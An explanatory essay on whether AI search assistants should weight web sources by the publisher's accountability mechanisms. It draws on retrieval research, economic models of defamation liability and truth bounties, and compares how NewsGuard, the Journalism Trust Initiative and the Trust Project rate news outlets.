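# Should AI systems weight sources by their institutional accountability mechanisms?

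## What would it mean for an AI assistant to weight sources by accountability?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and summarizing what they find. An assistant that weighted sources by accountability would give a source more influence on its answer if someone could make that source explain its errors or penalize it for them. A newspaper with editors, a corrections page and a legal department would count for more, other things being equal, than an anonymous website. Supporters hope this would reduce false answers. Critics expect it to favour large outlets and to give whoever draws up the ratings some influence over what the public reads.

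Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether the schools in her town have lead in their drinking water. The search turns up two recent pages. The local newspaper reports that tests found too much lead at two schools; the article names its reporter, and the paper has an editor and a corrections page. An anonymous website puts the number at eleven and accuses the council of hiding the rest. Both pages are equally relevant, and neither links to the test results. The anonymous author may be a crank or a council employee who has the full laboratory report. The assistant has to decide whether to answer two, eleven, or both, and how confident to sound. It also has to decide, by design or by default, whether the editor and the corrections page are a reason to prefer the newspaper's figure.

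### Where a weight could enter

A language model learns from a large body of text and can answer from that alone. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's optional search function, lists established facts, mathematics and coding concepts among the subjects on which Claude answers without searching. The model's developer could weight sources by accountability during training by including more text from more accountable publishers. But it would be hard to trace any one publisher's influence on a particular answer, and training text cannot cover this morning's news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 five-option questions about same-day BBC stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). When they tested the effect of search, accuracy was 89 to 97% with it and 51 to 61% without it.

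Retrieval is the step in which the assistant looks for documents. When ChatGPT works with outside search providers, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Claude's search tool returns each result's address, title, date of last update and page content. None of these fields records who owns the site, whether an editor read the article or whether the publisher issues corrections. An assistant that weighs accountability has to get that information from what the model has learned about the publisher, from the site itself, or from a rating body, which is an organisation that scores or certifies news sources.

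Some of the selection also happens where users can't see it. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes two analyses in which ChatGPT's cited sources changed as its searches moved between internal retrieval pipelines. Chris Green, who ran one of them, captured 9,946 completed searches and found that a pipeline internally labeled "Labrador" supplied 88.1% of the primary search sources. ChatGPT's citations don't show these labels.

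Ranking orders the candidate pages and so largely determines which of them the model reads. OpenAI describes its ranking factors as "intended to help users find relevant, reliable information". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, names user intent, relevance and recency as factors. It does not name accountability, though OpenAI does not present the list as complete.

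The arithmetic of a weight at this step can be very simple. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each document a prior, a number that expresses how far to trust its type of source before reading it, and multiplies the document's similarity to the query by that number:

score = similarity × prior

If both pages about the schools had a similarity of 0.8, and newspapers had a prior of 0.9 against 0.5 for anonymous sites, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.40. (These values are only for illustration.) On a collection of 120 health documents, the method retrieved less adversarial material than ranking by similarity alone and had better precision. The collection is tiny compared with the web, and a prior for a whole type of source does not reflect whether a particular newspaper corrects its mistakes.

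The model then reads the pages kept after ranking, following the developer's instructions. *RAG-Stress* (2026) contains two alternative instructions, a strict one to follow the documents even when they look mistaken and a soft one to prefer the model's own knowledge where the documents contradict well-known facts. Both concern the balance between documents and memory, but a developer could also instruct the model to consider whether a source has editors and issues corrections.

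Weighting sources by accountability probably has more effect when it changes which pages an assistant retrieves than when it changes how the model reads them. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of errors to retrieval, meaning the chatbot had found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it had a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. The study doesn't show which pages a chatbot should retrieve, though, because its questions came from specific BBC articles, and a chatbot could fail by finding a respectable article with different details.

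Sometimes the retrieved pages contradict each other, as in the parent's case. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) divides the model's task here into working out which document makes which claim, how the documents relate, and whether what remains is enough for an answer. The model shouldn't refuse whenever sources disagree, because it can often still give a narrower answer ("at least two schools"). *ArbGraph* (2026) gives each claim a credibility score *p* between 0 and 1. It addresses the most important conflicts first, revises the scores as supporting evidence comes in, and holds off deciding when there is too little evidence to be confident. A source's accountability could set the starting score for its claims.

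Citing is the last step, and citations are an imperfect record of the earlier ones. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the relevant websites that assistants visited with the websites they cited. For Perplexity's Sonar models, it reports a median of ten sites visited and a median gap of five between visits and citations. A page can therefore shape an answer without being cited, so a developer who favoured accountable sources only in the citations would make the answer look better without changing its content.

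### What makes a source accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks this relationship into steps, beginning with answerability (the duty to give reasons), and notes that the consequences can be positive or negative. If the actor is a publisher, the forum may be its readers, an editor, a court or a press council, which differ a good deal in what they can do to the publisher.

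A corrections policy commits a publisher to admitting its errors in public, but the penalty is mostly embarrassment, and the publisher usually decides for itself whether it made an error. Editorial review makes the writer answer to an editor who can demand evidence, drop the story and decide who gets the next assignment. Legal liability carries a heavier penalty, because a person defamed by a false report can sue for damages, provided that the publisher can be identified, is within the court's reach and has money to pay. But defamation law protects reputations, and many false statements, such as one about the side effects of a herb, damage no one's reputation. Outside complaint bodies include press councils, which rule on complaints from readers. Some are established by law, as Denmark's is, while others are voluntary and depend on the cooperation of the newspapers they judge.

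Disclosing who owns and writes a publication does not by itself oblige anyone to answer for anything, but the other accountability mechanisms depend on it. The council in the lead case can complain to the newspaper's editor or sue its owner, but it can do neither to a website whose operator it cannot find.

Accountability is different from reliability, which here means how often a source's factual claims are true. A tabloid can have editors, lawyers and a press council overseeing it and still regularly print false stories if those stories earn more than the complaints cost. A pseudonymous engineer who writes about bridge failures may go ten years without a serious error despite answering to no one.

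Accountability is also different from popularity, since a small-town weekly with a few hundred readers may have an editor when a video presenter with millions of followers has none. Official status doesn't guarantee accountability either. A national statistics office that publishes its revisions and answers to a parliament is accountable, but a ministry in a country without independent courts or newspapers may not be. Political leaning is a separate matter too, because a conservative magazine and a socialist one can have identical corrections policies. Data on traffic or government web addresses are much easier to get than data on which sources correct their errors, so a developer who settles for the easy data will build a system that weights popularity or official status instead of accountability.

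### Labels, weights and allowlists

The mildest policy is to label sources. The assistant ranks and reads them as before, but tells the user what it knows about them and lets the user decide how much weight to give each. The parent would get both numbers, with a note that one comes from a named reporter at a paper with a corrections page and the other from a site that does not disclose who runs it.

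Under a weighting policy the assistant does part of it for her, but other evidence can outweigh a source's accountability. Suppose accountability alone puts the odds at 7 to 3 in favor of the newspaper's figure of two schools over the website's eleven (the numbers are again invented). The assistant then finds a laboratory report of a kind that is ten times as likely to turn up if eleven is right as if two is. Multiplying the website's side by ten makes the odds 7 to 30, so the probability that eleven is right is now 30/37, or about 81%. *ArbGraph* keeps its scores as log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so evidence of this kind is added instead of multiplied.

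An allowlist is a fixed list of the only sources the system may use. In terms of the odds, a site off the list starts at zero, so multiplying by ten leaves it at zero. The assistant would never see the anonymous page, and it would see the laboratory report only if the report were on an approved site. Developers who build on Claude can already impose an allowlist through a search tool setting that restricts results to the domains they name.

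In June 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that has rated news sites since 2018, launched a consumer chatbot based on this principle, called NewsGuard AI. It draws only on the 12,000 sources that the company considers generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. The approved sources include opinion sites from across the political spectrum, single-author websites, Substack newsletters, and state and local government sites. A one-person newsletter may well have no editor, so NewsGuard evidently does not judge sources by accountability alone.

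### How many people this affects

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of some 97,500 people in 48 markets, found that 10% get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use ranges from 4% in the United Kingdom to well over 10% in some countries, including South Korea at 14%, and it did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report. But 33% of the people who use chatbots for news say they ask them to assess the reliability of a news source. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Many users therefore already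 ask for the kind of judgement that accountability weighting would build in.

American figures are similar for news but much higher for AI answers in general. In August 2025, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did. A third of those who used chatbots for news found it hard to tell what was true. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots by February 2026, and its *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* found that 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Each of those summaries involves a choice of sources, whether or not its subject is news.

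Estimates of how often people check that choice depend on which people are counted. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through to the original source, close to the 44% for search engines. A much lower figure of 4% also circulates, but it is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* presents the 4% beside a figure for active users, although the two percentages are shares of different groups.

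Records of actual behaviour show lower rates than the 42%. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website, against 31.1% of Google queries. The sessions cover every use of ChatGPT, including many with no web search and so no links to click, so the 5.4% doesn't directly measure how news readers behave. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that when Google's results included a summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits.

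This evidence doesn't support an exact figure for the true rate for news, but it is likely to be well below what people report about themselves. This matters for the choice of policy because a label in the text of the answer will reach most readers, but few will see one that they must open a source to find. Readers who don't see a label have only the assistant's selection of sources as a check.

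## Why might an accountable source be more accurate?

A publisher that expects to pay for its errors has a reason to check claims before publishing them, and a reader who knows this has a reason to believe more of what it publishes. Economists and legal scholars have developed this argument mostly for defamation law, but the logic covers any accountability mechanism. In its simplest form, a publisher will run a claim without checking it only if

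gain > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

A publisher that doesn't check a claim can save a reporter's time and attract readers by running the story first. It is caught only if the claim is false and someone proves that and can find the publisher. It may then have to pay damages and legal fees, print an awkward correction, or face a press council's ruling or cancelled subscriptions.

Suppose the newspaper in the lead case receives a tip that a contractor falsified the schools' water tests. (All figures here are invented.) Checking the tip would take a reporter two days and cost $1,500. The editor estimates a 5% chance of being caught in an error, which would cost the paper $100,000. The expected cost of running the tip unchecked is therefore $5,000, so she sends the reporter. The anonymous website gets the same tip. The contractor would struggle to find its operator, so the chance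 of being caught is perhaps 0.5%, and the operator has only $2,000 to lose. The expected cost is $10, so the operator publishes the tip unchecked.

The editor would also skip the check if she were surer of the tip. At a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost falls to $1,000, which is less than the $1,500 price of checking. Accountability should therefore lead sources to do more checking of doubtful claims that could hurt someone, but rather little of routine ones. It also doesn't make a source competent. A newspaper where nobody can read a laboratory report may pay for the check and still get the number of schools wrong.

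### What a reader can infer from one report

Readers rarely see how carefully a publisher checked a story, so they have to go by how it usually behaves. Take two outlets that hear the same rumours, again with invented numbers. Outlet A pays for its errors. It reports true events with probability 0.5 and false ones with probability 0.05. Outlet B pays nothing, and reports true events with probability 0.5 and false ones with probability 0.25. Before reading either outlet, the reader thinks it equally likely that a certain event did or did not happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives her belief after a report:

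- Outlet A: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 91%
- Outlet B: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 67%

Both outlets report the same number of true events, but one in three of B's reports is false, against one in eleven of A's. The result depends on the ratio between an outlet's two rates, which is 10 for A and 2 for B, and on how plausible the event was to begin with. If the reader initially thinks the event is 10% likely, A's report raises her belief only to 53%, and B's to 18%.

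Accountability matters only as evidence of how often an outlet reports things that did not happen. The formula doesn't include accountability itself, so a reader who already knew that rate could ignore the corrections page. Only tests on real outlets can show how good this evidence is.

### Defamation law as a signal

The economic theory behind this began in 1970, when George Akerlof argued that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the market fills with bad ones. Hemel (2019), in *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech*, applies the argument to information. True claims generally cost more to produce than false ones, and readers who can't tell the difference won't reward true claims with more money or esteem. Akerlof's remedies for the car market included guarantees, reputation and certification,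 and Hemel finds a counterpart to each in publishing.

Some speakers promise to pay if their claims prove false. In an English case of 1893, a company had promised £100 to anyone who used its "smoke ball" as directed and still caught the flu, and the court held it to the promise. A museum owner in Missouri had to pay $10,000 after he claimed that Jesse James had lived into the 1950s and offered that sum to anyone who could prove him wrong. Such offers are rare, and courts don't always enforce them. But defamation law creates a similar guarantee for every damaging factual claim about a person, since the publisher may have to pay if the claim is false. *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (Hemel and Porat, 2019) calls the result a "warming effect". Liability makes statements more credible, which may raise the quality and quantity of speech. Hemel also cites Oren Bar-Gill and Assaf Hamdani, who emphasize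 that liability encourages publishers to invest more in verification.

Arbel and Mungan (2019), in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, agree that liability makes statements more credible but argue that this can do harm. In their example, 100 diners are each on the way to a different restaurant, and 20 of the restaurants are bad. A diner will go as long as the risk that the restaurant is bad is no more than 40%. Each diner meets a former employee of the restaurant and asks about it. Sixty of these employees are honest, 20 would get slight satisfaction from disparaging their old employer, and 20 would get great satisfaction from it.

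Without liability, all 40 dishonest employees give a bad review regardless of the truth. The diners hear 52 bad reviews, of which 20 (38%) are true. That share is below their limit, so they still eat at all 100 restaurants. With strict liability, the 20 mildly resentful employees stop lying, because a lawsuit would cost them more than the lie is worth. The diners then hear 36 bad reviews, of which 20 (56%) are true, and they avoid all 36 restaurants. Liability halves the false reviews from 32 to 16, but the 16 good restaurants that still get one lose their customers, when none did before. Arbel and Mungan call this a "seesaw dynamic", in which each falsehood becomes more credible as falsehoods become rarer.

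They are concerned with the people and businesses that false claims hurt, but liability leaves the diners better off on the same numbers. A diner who accepts at most a 40% risk of a bad meal minds a bad meal one and a half times as much as she values a good one. The diners avoid 20 bad meals, which is worth as much to them as 30 good ones, and miss 16 good ones. Likewise, an assistant that relies on accountable sources could give its users better answers on average while doing more damage to the few people whom those sources falsely accuse.

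In *The Credibility Effect*, Arbel (2022) tested whether people find accusations more believable when false ones are likely to lead to a lawsuit. Arbel gave 200 online participants a short description of the law in an imaginary state. Half were told that people who make false accusations there are likely to be sued and pay substantial damages, and half were told that they are not. All then read accusations in a newspaper, a television report, a social media post and a blog, and rated the chance that each was true. Average ratings were 19% higher in the group told that lawsuits were likely. The newspaper story averaged 73.5 out of 100 in that group and 62.7 in the other, while the blog post averaged 61.1 and 50.9. Because Arbel had just explained the law to the participants, the experiment shows that people can take liability into account, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when they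 read the news.

In a second study, 200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom rated four allegations before the survey mentioned defamation. They then estimated the target's chance of winning a lawsuit if the allegation was false. The correlation between the ratings and the estimates was 0.21, so each explains about 4% of the variation in the other. For a newspaper story about a local politician, the correlation was close to zero. Arbel suggests that American legal protection for reporting on public matters may explain the near-zero correlation, although half the participants were British.

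Liability also affected what people inferred when the target of an accusation did nothing. Participants in the first study rated whether a woman's failure to sue a blogger meant that she was guilty, averaging 53 out of 100 under the effective law and 16 under the ineffective one. An assistant could make the same mistake by treating an accusation as confirmed because it appeared in an accountable newspaper and nobody sued, when many innocent people can't afford to. These experiments measure what people believe, so the results would have been the same even if liability did nothing to improve accuracy.

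### Staking money on a claim

Publishers could also volunteer to pay a penalty for false statements. In *Truth Bounties*, Arbel and Gilbert (2024) propose that individuals and media outlets pledge money behind particular statements. Anyone could claim the money by presenting private arbitrators with evidence that the statement was false. Readers would see whether a statement had a bounty, whether anyone had challenged it and whether the challenge had succeeded.

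Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $10,000 bounty earns a publisher extra trust worth $500. Offering the bounty is worthwhile only if the publisher thinks it has less than a 5% chance of losing the money, so a reader can infer that the publisher is at least that confident. The bounty increases both the publisher's loss if it is wrong and the chance that someone finds the error, because it pays strangers to look. Each bounty also applies to a single statement, so it is better evidence about that statement than the website's general reputation.

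Gilbert told the University of Virginia School of Law that a freelancer could put the money in escrow, while a large newspaper could pay an insurer to cover its losses. Insurance would weaken the newspaper's incentive to check its claims unless the insurer charged careless newspapers more. If it did, the premium would be a useful measure of reliability. The same page reports that Arbel and Gilbert have founded a nonprofit, Pledged, to implement the idea. Cicero built a prototype platform in a student project also titled *Truth Bounties*.

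A bounty might also attract frivolous challenges. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) quotes Arbel and Gilbert's suggestion that challengers pay a fee set at a single-digit percentage of the bounty. Leaving aside the cost of gathering evidence, a 5% fee on a $10,000 bounty, or $500, would deter only challengers who thought they had less than a 5% chance of winning, so it would screen out little more than hopeless complaints.

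Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *Truth warrants*, a doctoral thesis, tested a feature that let social media users accept financial responsibility for what they shared. It reports that, across three large studies, the feature improved both the quality of the news people shared and their perception of its accuracy. But deciding whether to share a headline is a much smaller task than reporting a story, and these studies don't show that newsrooms would check more. Harper and Bambauer note that a false guarantee may make a claim more credible to listeners until a challenge succeeds.

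A bounty should also help sort honest speakers from dishonest ones, because dishonest speakers would lose their money more often. According to an article on political advertising in Communications of the ACM, a politician of low integrity could afford only small pledges and would keep losing them. The argument is weaker if a dishonest politician has rich donors and could treat the lost pledges as an advertising expense.

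The harder problem is that many claims are not simply true or false. Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*, point out that the number of cancer deaths is rising while the age-standardized rate is not. The outcome of a bounty on the claim "cancer deaths are rising" would therefore depend on which measure the arbitrators chose. They also doubt that the public would trust the arbitrators, and ask which version of a news story the bounty should cover if the publisher updates it through the day. *News Accuracy Bonds*, a similar proposal, covers only claims that someone could prove wrong to a neutral judge who is expert and attentive. That would include a claim about how many schools have lead in their water, but probably not a claim that the council neglected those schools.

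### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should decide which of two rival experts to believe when she can't judge the subject herself. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, qualified people's assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

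Accountability resembles evidence about an expert's interests, though it is not itself on the list. Evidence about interests usually counts against an expert, as when a drug company pays for a study of its own drug, but an accountability mechanism gives the expert an interest in being right. It can also produce other evidence on the list. Press council rulings and published corrections become part of a track record, and a newspaper that has to answer a complaint may publish its reasons. Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from how well an expert responds to criticism, even without understanding the whole argument. If the council disputes the newspaper's figure and the editor produces the laboratory results, the parent learns more than she could from knowing that a complaints procedure exists.

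One reply to Goldman is that a layperson needs expertise to use his criteria well. To judge an expert's track record, for example, she has to know whether the past questions were hard and whether the answers were right. An AI assistant has read widely in most sciences, so it is often not a layperson. On a chemistry question it can assess the argument directly, and the author's accountability matters less. But its expertise doesn't tell it what happened in a particular town this morning, so for news it is in much the same position as Goldman's layperson.

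Goldman argued that additional experts add nothing if they merely repeat what the first one says. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects this as a general principle and says that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, if a newspaper has a good record of choosing which agencies to trust, its decision to reprint an agency's story may be evidence that the agency is reliable. This evidence could be stronger if the newspaper is held accountable for what it reprints.

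### Claims that liability doesn't cover

Defamation law covers only damage to reputations, so it gives the newspaper a reason to check whether the contractor falsified the water tests, but not to check its claims about how lead affects children. Arbel and Mungan list further gaps in American law, including opinions, statements about groups and other people's statements hosted online. If a reader falsely accuses the contractor in the comments under an article, the newspaper's liability is no reason to believe the accusation, even though it appears on the newspaper's website.

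For claims about science and statistics, the pressure to be accurate has to come from editors, corrections policies and journal retractions. A newspaper risks little by printing a wrong number about lead if nobody can sue over it, so the incentive argument alone doesn't predict that fear of lawsuits will make its health pages more accurate, though a newsroom that hires fact-checkers for fear of lawsuits may also use them there. A developer should therefore count a mechanism only for the claims it covers, so that exposure to lawsuits adds weight to a newspaper's accusations against a named person but not to its medical advice.

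Legal systems also differ in how they balance reputation against free expression, as Oxford Law Blogs' *Criminalising Speech or Civilising Debate?* (2025) describes. In the United States, public officials who sue have had to prove "actual malice" since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, meaning that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An American newspaper therefore risks less by making a false claim about the mayor than about a shopkeeper. Readers seem not to notice such differences, though an assistant could by looking up the rule. In Arbel's second study, Americans put the target's chance of winning at 76 out of 100 and Britons at 75.

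In some countries, liability discourages accurate reporting. If a newspaper faces ruin for truthfully accusing a minister but no penalty for falsely accusing a dissident, liability makes its reports about both less informative. Defenders of accountability weighting can reply that a court holds a publisher accountable for error only if it accepts truth as a defence and will rule against powerful people. Arbel and Mungan note that even in the United States, a sizable minority of states allow some claims over true statements made with bad intentions.

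### True reports that never appear

An honest publisher may also drop a true story because it can't prove it in court or can't afford the trial. Arbel and Mungan acknowledge that stricter law could suppress statements that are probably true but that the speaker can't conclusively prove. In the model in *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences*, very strict and very lax laws both make speech largely unreliable, because strict laws deter truthful criticism and lax laws don't deter frivolous statements. A moderate law is best in most of the cases the paper considers. How strict it should be depends heavily on how well courts can recognize a frivolous claim.

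An outlet's reports can remain good evidence even if fear of lawsuits stops it from publishing many true ones. In the earlier example, Outlet A reported true events with probability 0.5 and false ones with probability 0.05. If fear of lawsuits cut the first figure to 0.2, a report from A would still raise an even prior to 80%, compared with 67% for Outlet B. A would lose its advantage only if that figure fell to 0.1.

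Chilling does more damage to what a reader can infer from a source's silence. Originally, if A didn't report an event, the reader's belief in it would fall from 50% to 34%. If A reports only a tenth of true events, its silence lowers her belief only to 49%, so she learns almost nothing from it. The parent's newspaper named two schools. It may have left out the other nine because their water was clean, or because its lawyer thought the evidence was too weak. An assistant that gives extra weight to the newspaper's report should not give the same weight to its silence, especially about people who are known to sue.

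### When errors pay

Penalties do little to deter errors that readers reward, as with the tabloid whose false stories earn more than the complaints cost. Harper and Bambauer argue that many people want news that reinforces their beliefs and flatters their side. Gilbert concedes that truth bounties can do nothing for such readers. He thinks they could help people who want the truth but can't tell good sources from bad ones.

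Some publications have readers who pay for accuracy. Hemel's examples are the *New England Journal of Medicine* for health information and *Consumer Reports* for products, which have a lot to lose if they get facts wrong. Damage to their reputation can be a heavier penalty than any a court would impose. An AI system should therefore give an accountability mechanism less weight when the publisher profits from the kind of error in question.

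If AI assistants drew less on publishers that escape the consequences of their mistakes, those publishers would gain less from publishing unchecked claims. The effect is probably small at present for outlets that depend on advertising, because assistants send them few visitors. It would be larger for anyone who publishes to influence what assistants say.

### Why a count of corrections misleads

The number of corrections a publisher issues can be a misleading measure of error, because it depends on both how many mistakes the publisher makes and how many of those it admits. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 articles. The first makes 20 errors and corrects 15, while the second makes 80 and corrects four. Judged by corrections alone, the first would seem nearly four times as error-prone, even though it made a quarter as many mistakes and left five uncorrected, compared with 76 at the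 second.

According to Hemel, the editors of the *New York Times* published a note in May 2004 that described some of the paper's coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as misinformation. The note is similarly ambiguous, because it is evidence both that the newspaper made a serious error and that it was willing to say so. A newspaper that had printed the same claims and never mentioned them again would have fewer acknowledged errors on its record.

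If assistants lowered a publisher's weight for each correction, they would also give it a reason to stop publishing corrections. It would be safer to treat a working corrections page as mildly favourable and ignore the number of entries unless there is an independent estimate of the number of errors. The share of known errors that the publisher corrected is more useful, and it is 75% for the first newspaper and 5% for the second. Nobody can calculate that share from the corrections pages alone, so someone outside the two newspapers has to check a sample of their articles and see what each does when it learns of a mistake.

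## How can a source's accountability be measured?

Measuring a newsroom's accountability requires someone outside it to examine how it handles its mistakes, which several rating bodies already do for thousands of news sites. They use process criteria, which cover how a source works, such as whether it publishes corrections. These come closest to measuring accountability. They also use output criteria, which cover what a source has published, such as whether it has repeatedly made false claims, and are closer to measuring reliability. Some of the best-known ratings combine both in one number, so a developer who wants to weight accountability has to separate out the process criteria.

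### NewsGuard's nine criteria

At NewsGuard, an analyst trained as a journalist reads the site, investigates who owns it and gives it a pass or a fail on each of nine criteria. A pass earns all the points for that criterion and a fail earns none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the points below. (NewsGuard does not itself sort the criteria into output and process.)

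| Criterion | Points | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No significant level of false or seriously misleading content | 22 | Output |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 | Output |
| Effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | Process |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 | Output |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 | Output |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 | Process |
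| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 | Process |
| Disclosure of who is in charge | 5 | Process |
| Names and details of content creators | 5 | Process |

Output criteria therefore carry 62.5 points and process criteria 37.5. Two placements are debatable. Responsible reporting concerns how reporters gather facts, but an analyst judges it mainly from finished articles. NewsGuard groups corrections with the criteria on content, although the corrections criterion concerns what a site does after an error. The weights have been steady for years. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a dataset of news articles, lists the same points for the seven heaviest criteria, though the first criterion was then whether a site "repeatedly" published false content.

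To pass NewsGuard's corrections criterion, a site normally needs to have published at least one visible correction a year, but it doesn't need a written policy. A site fails if it repeatedly edits out errors without saying so, or if it corrects them only because NewsGuard called. An honest newspaper doesn't lose points for a long corrections page, since 15 corrections count the same as one. But a careful newsletter that publishes 20 articles a year could easily go twelve months without an error, and it would lose the same 12.5 points as one that hid its errors.

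NewsGuard gives full points for criteria that don't apply, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for labeling ads. But a site loses 5 points if its reporters withhold their names for fear of reprisal, which NewsGuard acknowledges as a weakness. Satire sites and platforms for users' posts get a written description but no score.

NewsGuard places each site in one of five bands based on its total score. A perfect 100 is "High Credibility", 75 to 99 is "Generally Credible" and 60 to 74 is "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard calls any site below 60 unreliable, advising caution for scores from 40 to 59 and "maximum caution" for scores below 40.

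At least one senior editor and NewsGuard's co-chief executives review each rating. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment first and includes the reply in the published assessment. The publisher can also complain afterwards, and NewsGuard posts the complaint on its website. The company remains the judge of its own ratings, but it sometimes changes them. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, published NewsGuard's explanation of why it raised the *Daily Mail* to a passing rating after a senior executive at the paper objected. He had pointed out that the *Mail*'s website published 144,000 articles in a year. NewsGuard declined to set an acceptable percentage of false articles but agreed that it should take volume into account.

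### What a passing score can hide

A site that fails only NewsGuard's criteria on false content and responsible reporting loses 22 + 18 = 40 points and scores 60, which is just enough for "Credible with Exceptions". The site would therefore pass even though NewsGuard believes it could seriously mislead its visitors.

The two failures tend to occur together because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason to fail the second. But a site that publishes a lot of false content will often fail on corrections or headlines too, which would lower its score from 60 to 47.5 or 50. To stay at 60, it would have to keep publishing significant falsehoods under accurate headlines while correcting enough of them to pass. The rules allow this combination, but it is probably rare, and NewsGuard names no site that has it in its description of the rules.

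The opposite case matters more for accountability weighting. A site with a hidden owner, no named editor or authors, unlabeled advertising and no corrections would fail all five process criteria but still score 62.5 if its content passed. The council couldn't find anyone to sue over the anonymous website in the lead case, yet that site would score 82.5, well into "Generally Credible", if it met the other six criteria, including the one on corrections. A developer who used the total score to measure accountability would mostly be measuring content. The results on the separate criteria are more useful, and NewsGuard supplies them to customers along with more than 30 descriptive fields for each source, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*.

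Fox News fit this pattern in August 2018, when it failed the criteria on corrections, ownership and who is in charge but passed the other six (Nieman Lab, 2018). Those three are worth 25 points in total, so failing them leaves a score of 75. Truth or Fiction quotes a later report that Fox's score had dropped by 12.5 points, the weight of one mid-sized criterion, to below 60.

A pass mark exaggerates such changes, and studies differ in where they set it. *MurkySky* (2025), a system for tracking news on the social network Bluesky, uses 60 as the line between reliable and unreliable. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) classes sites at 30 or below as low in credibility and those at 60 or above as high, after finding that the ratings in its data clustered towards the two ends. In *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*,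 Luehring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) compared versions of NewsGuard's database over time. Results based on the full 0–100 score were stable, but splitting sites into two groups could distort trends, as with an apparent spike after 2020 in the untrustworthy links that Republicans shared. They also note that outsiders can't reproduce the ratings. An assistant that used the full score would at least avoid treating 59 and 60 as different kinds of source.

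### Certifying the process

The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders launched in 2019, uses process criteria only. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ* describes three stages:

1. The outlet assesses itself against 130 criteria on matters such as ownership, editorial independence and corrections. The questionnaire takes a couple of hours, though collecting the evidence can take weeks.
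2. It publishes its answers in a transparency report. It has to answer the mandatory questions, but it can publish the report whatever the answers are.
3. If it wants a certificate, it pays an accredited outside firm to audit it. The certificate lasts two years, with a further check during that time.

Registering with the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), publishing a report and passing an outside audit provide different amounts of evidence that an outlet is accountable. JTI now counts over 2,600 outlets in 135 countries as users, and more than 900 of them have published their reports. At an earlier count of 2,000 outlets, 600 had published reports and only 100 had passed an outside audit. An assistant that treated registration as a sign of accountability would be giving most of these outlets credit for only starting or completing a form.

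The auditors have the same conflict of interest as company auditors. The outlet pays the auditor and can choose another firm when the certificate expires, so a strict auditor might lose customers. The main safeguard is that audit firms need accreditation under an international standard for certification bodies. The *FAQ* describes no appeal for an outlet that fails. Auditors don't judge whether individual articles are true. JTI reasons that responsible practices are more likely to produce reliable journalism, but that claim needs its own evidence.

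The Trust Project, a nonprofit consortium of news organizations, also certifies outlets without scoring their articles. Its eight "Trust Indicators" are disclosures about the outlet's standards, the journalist's expertise, the type of article, its sources, the reporting methods, local sourcing, diverse voices and readers' feedback. Only established organizations that produce mostly original journalism can apply. The Trust Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an application, a review by a committee of leaders from existing member sites, and a compliance check before the outlet can display the Trust Mark. Competitors therefore help decide who gets in. Staff later recheck sites from time to time. The project hears serious complaints in confidence and can withdraw the mark, and the outlet then has a month to appeal. This is the clearest appeals process among these systems.

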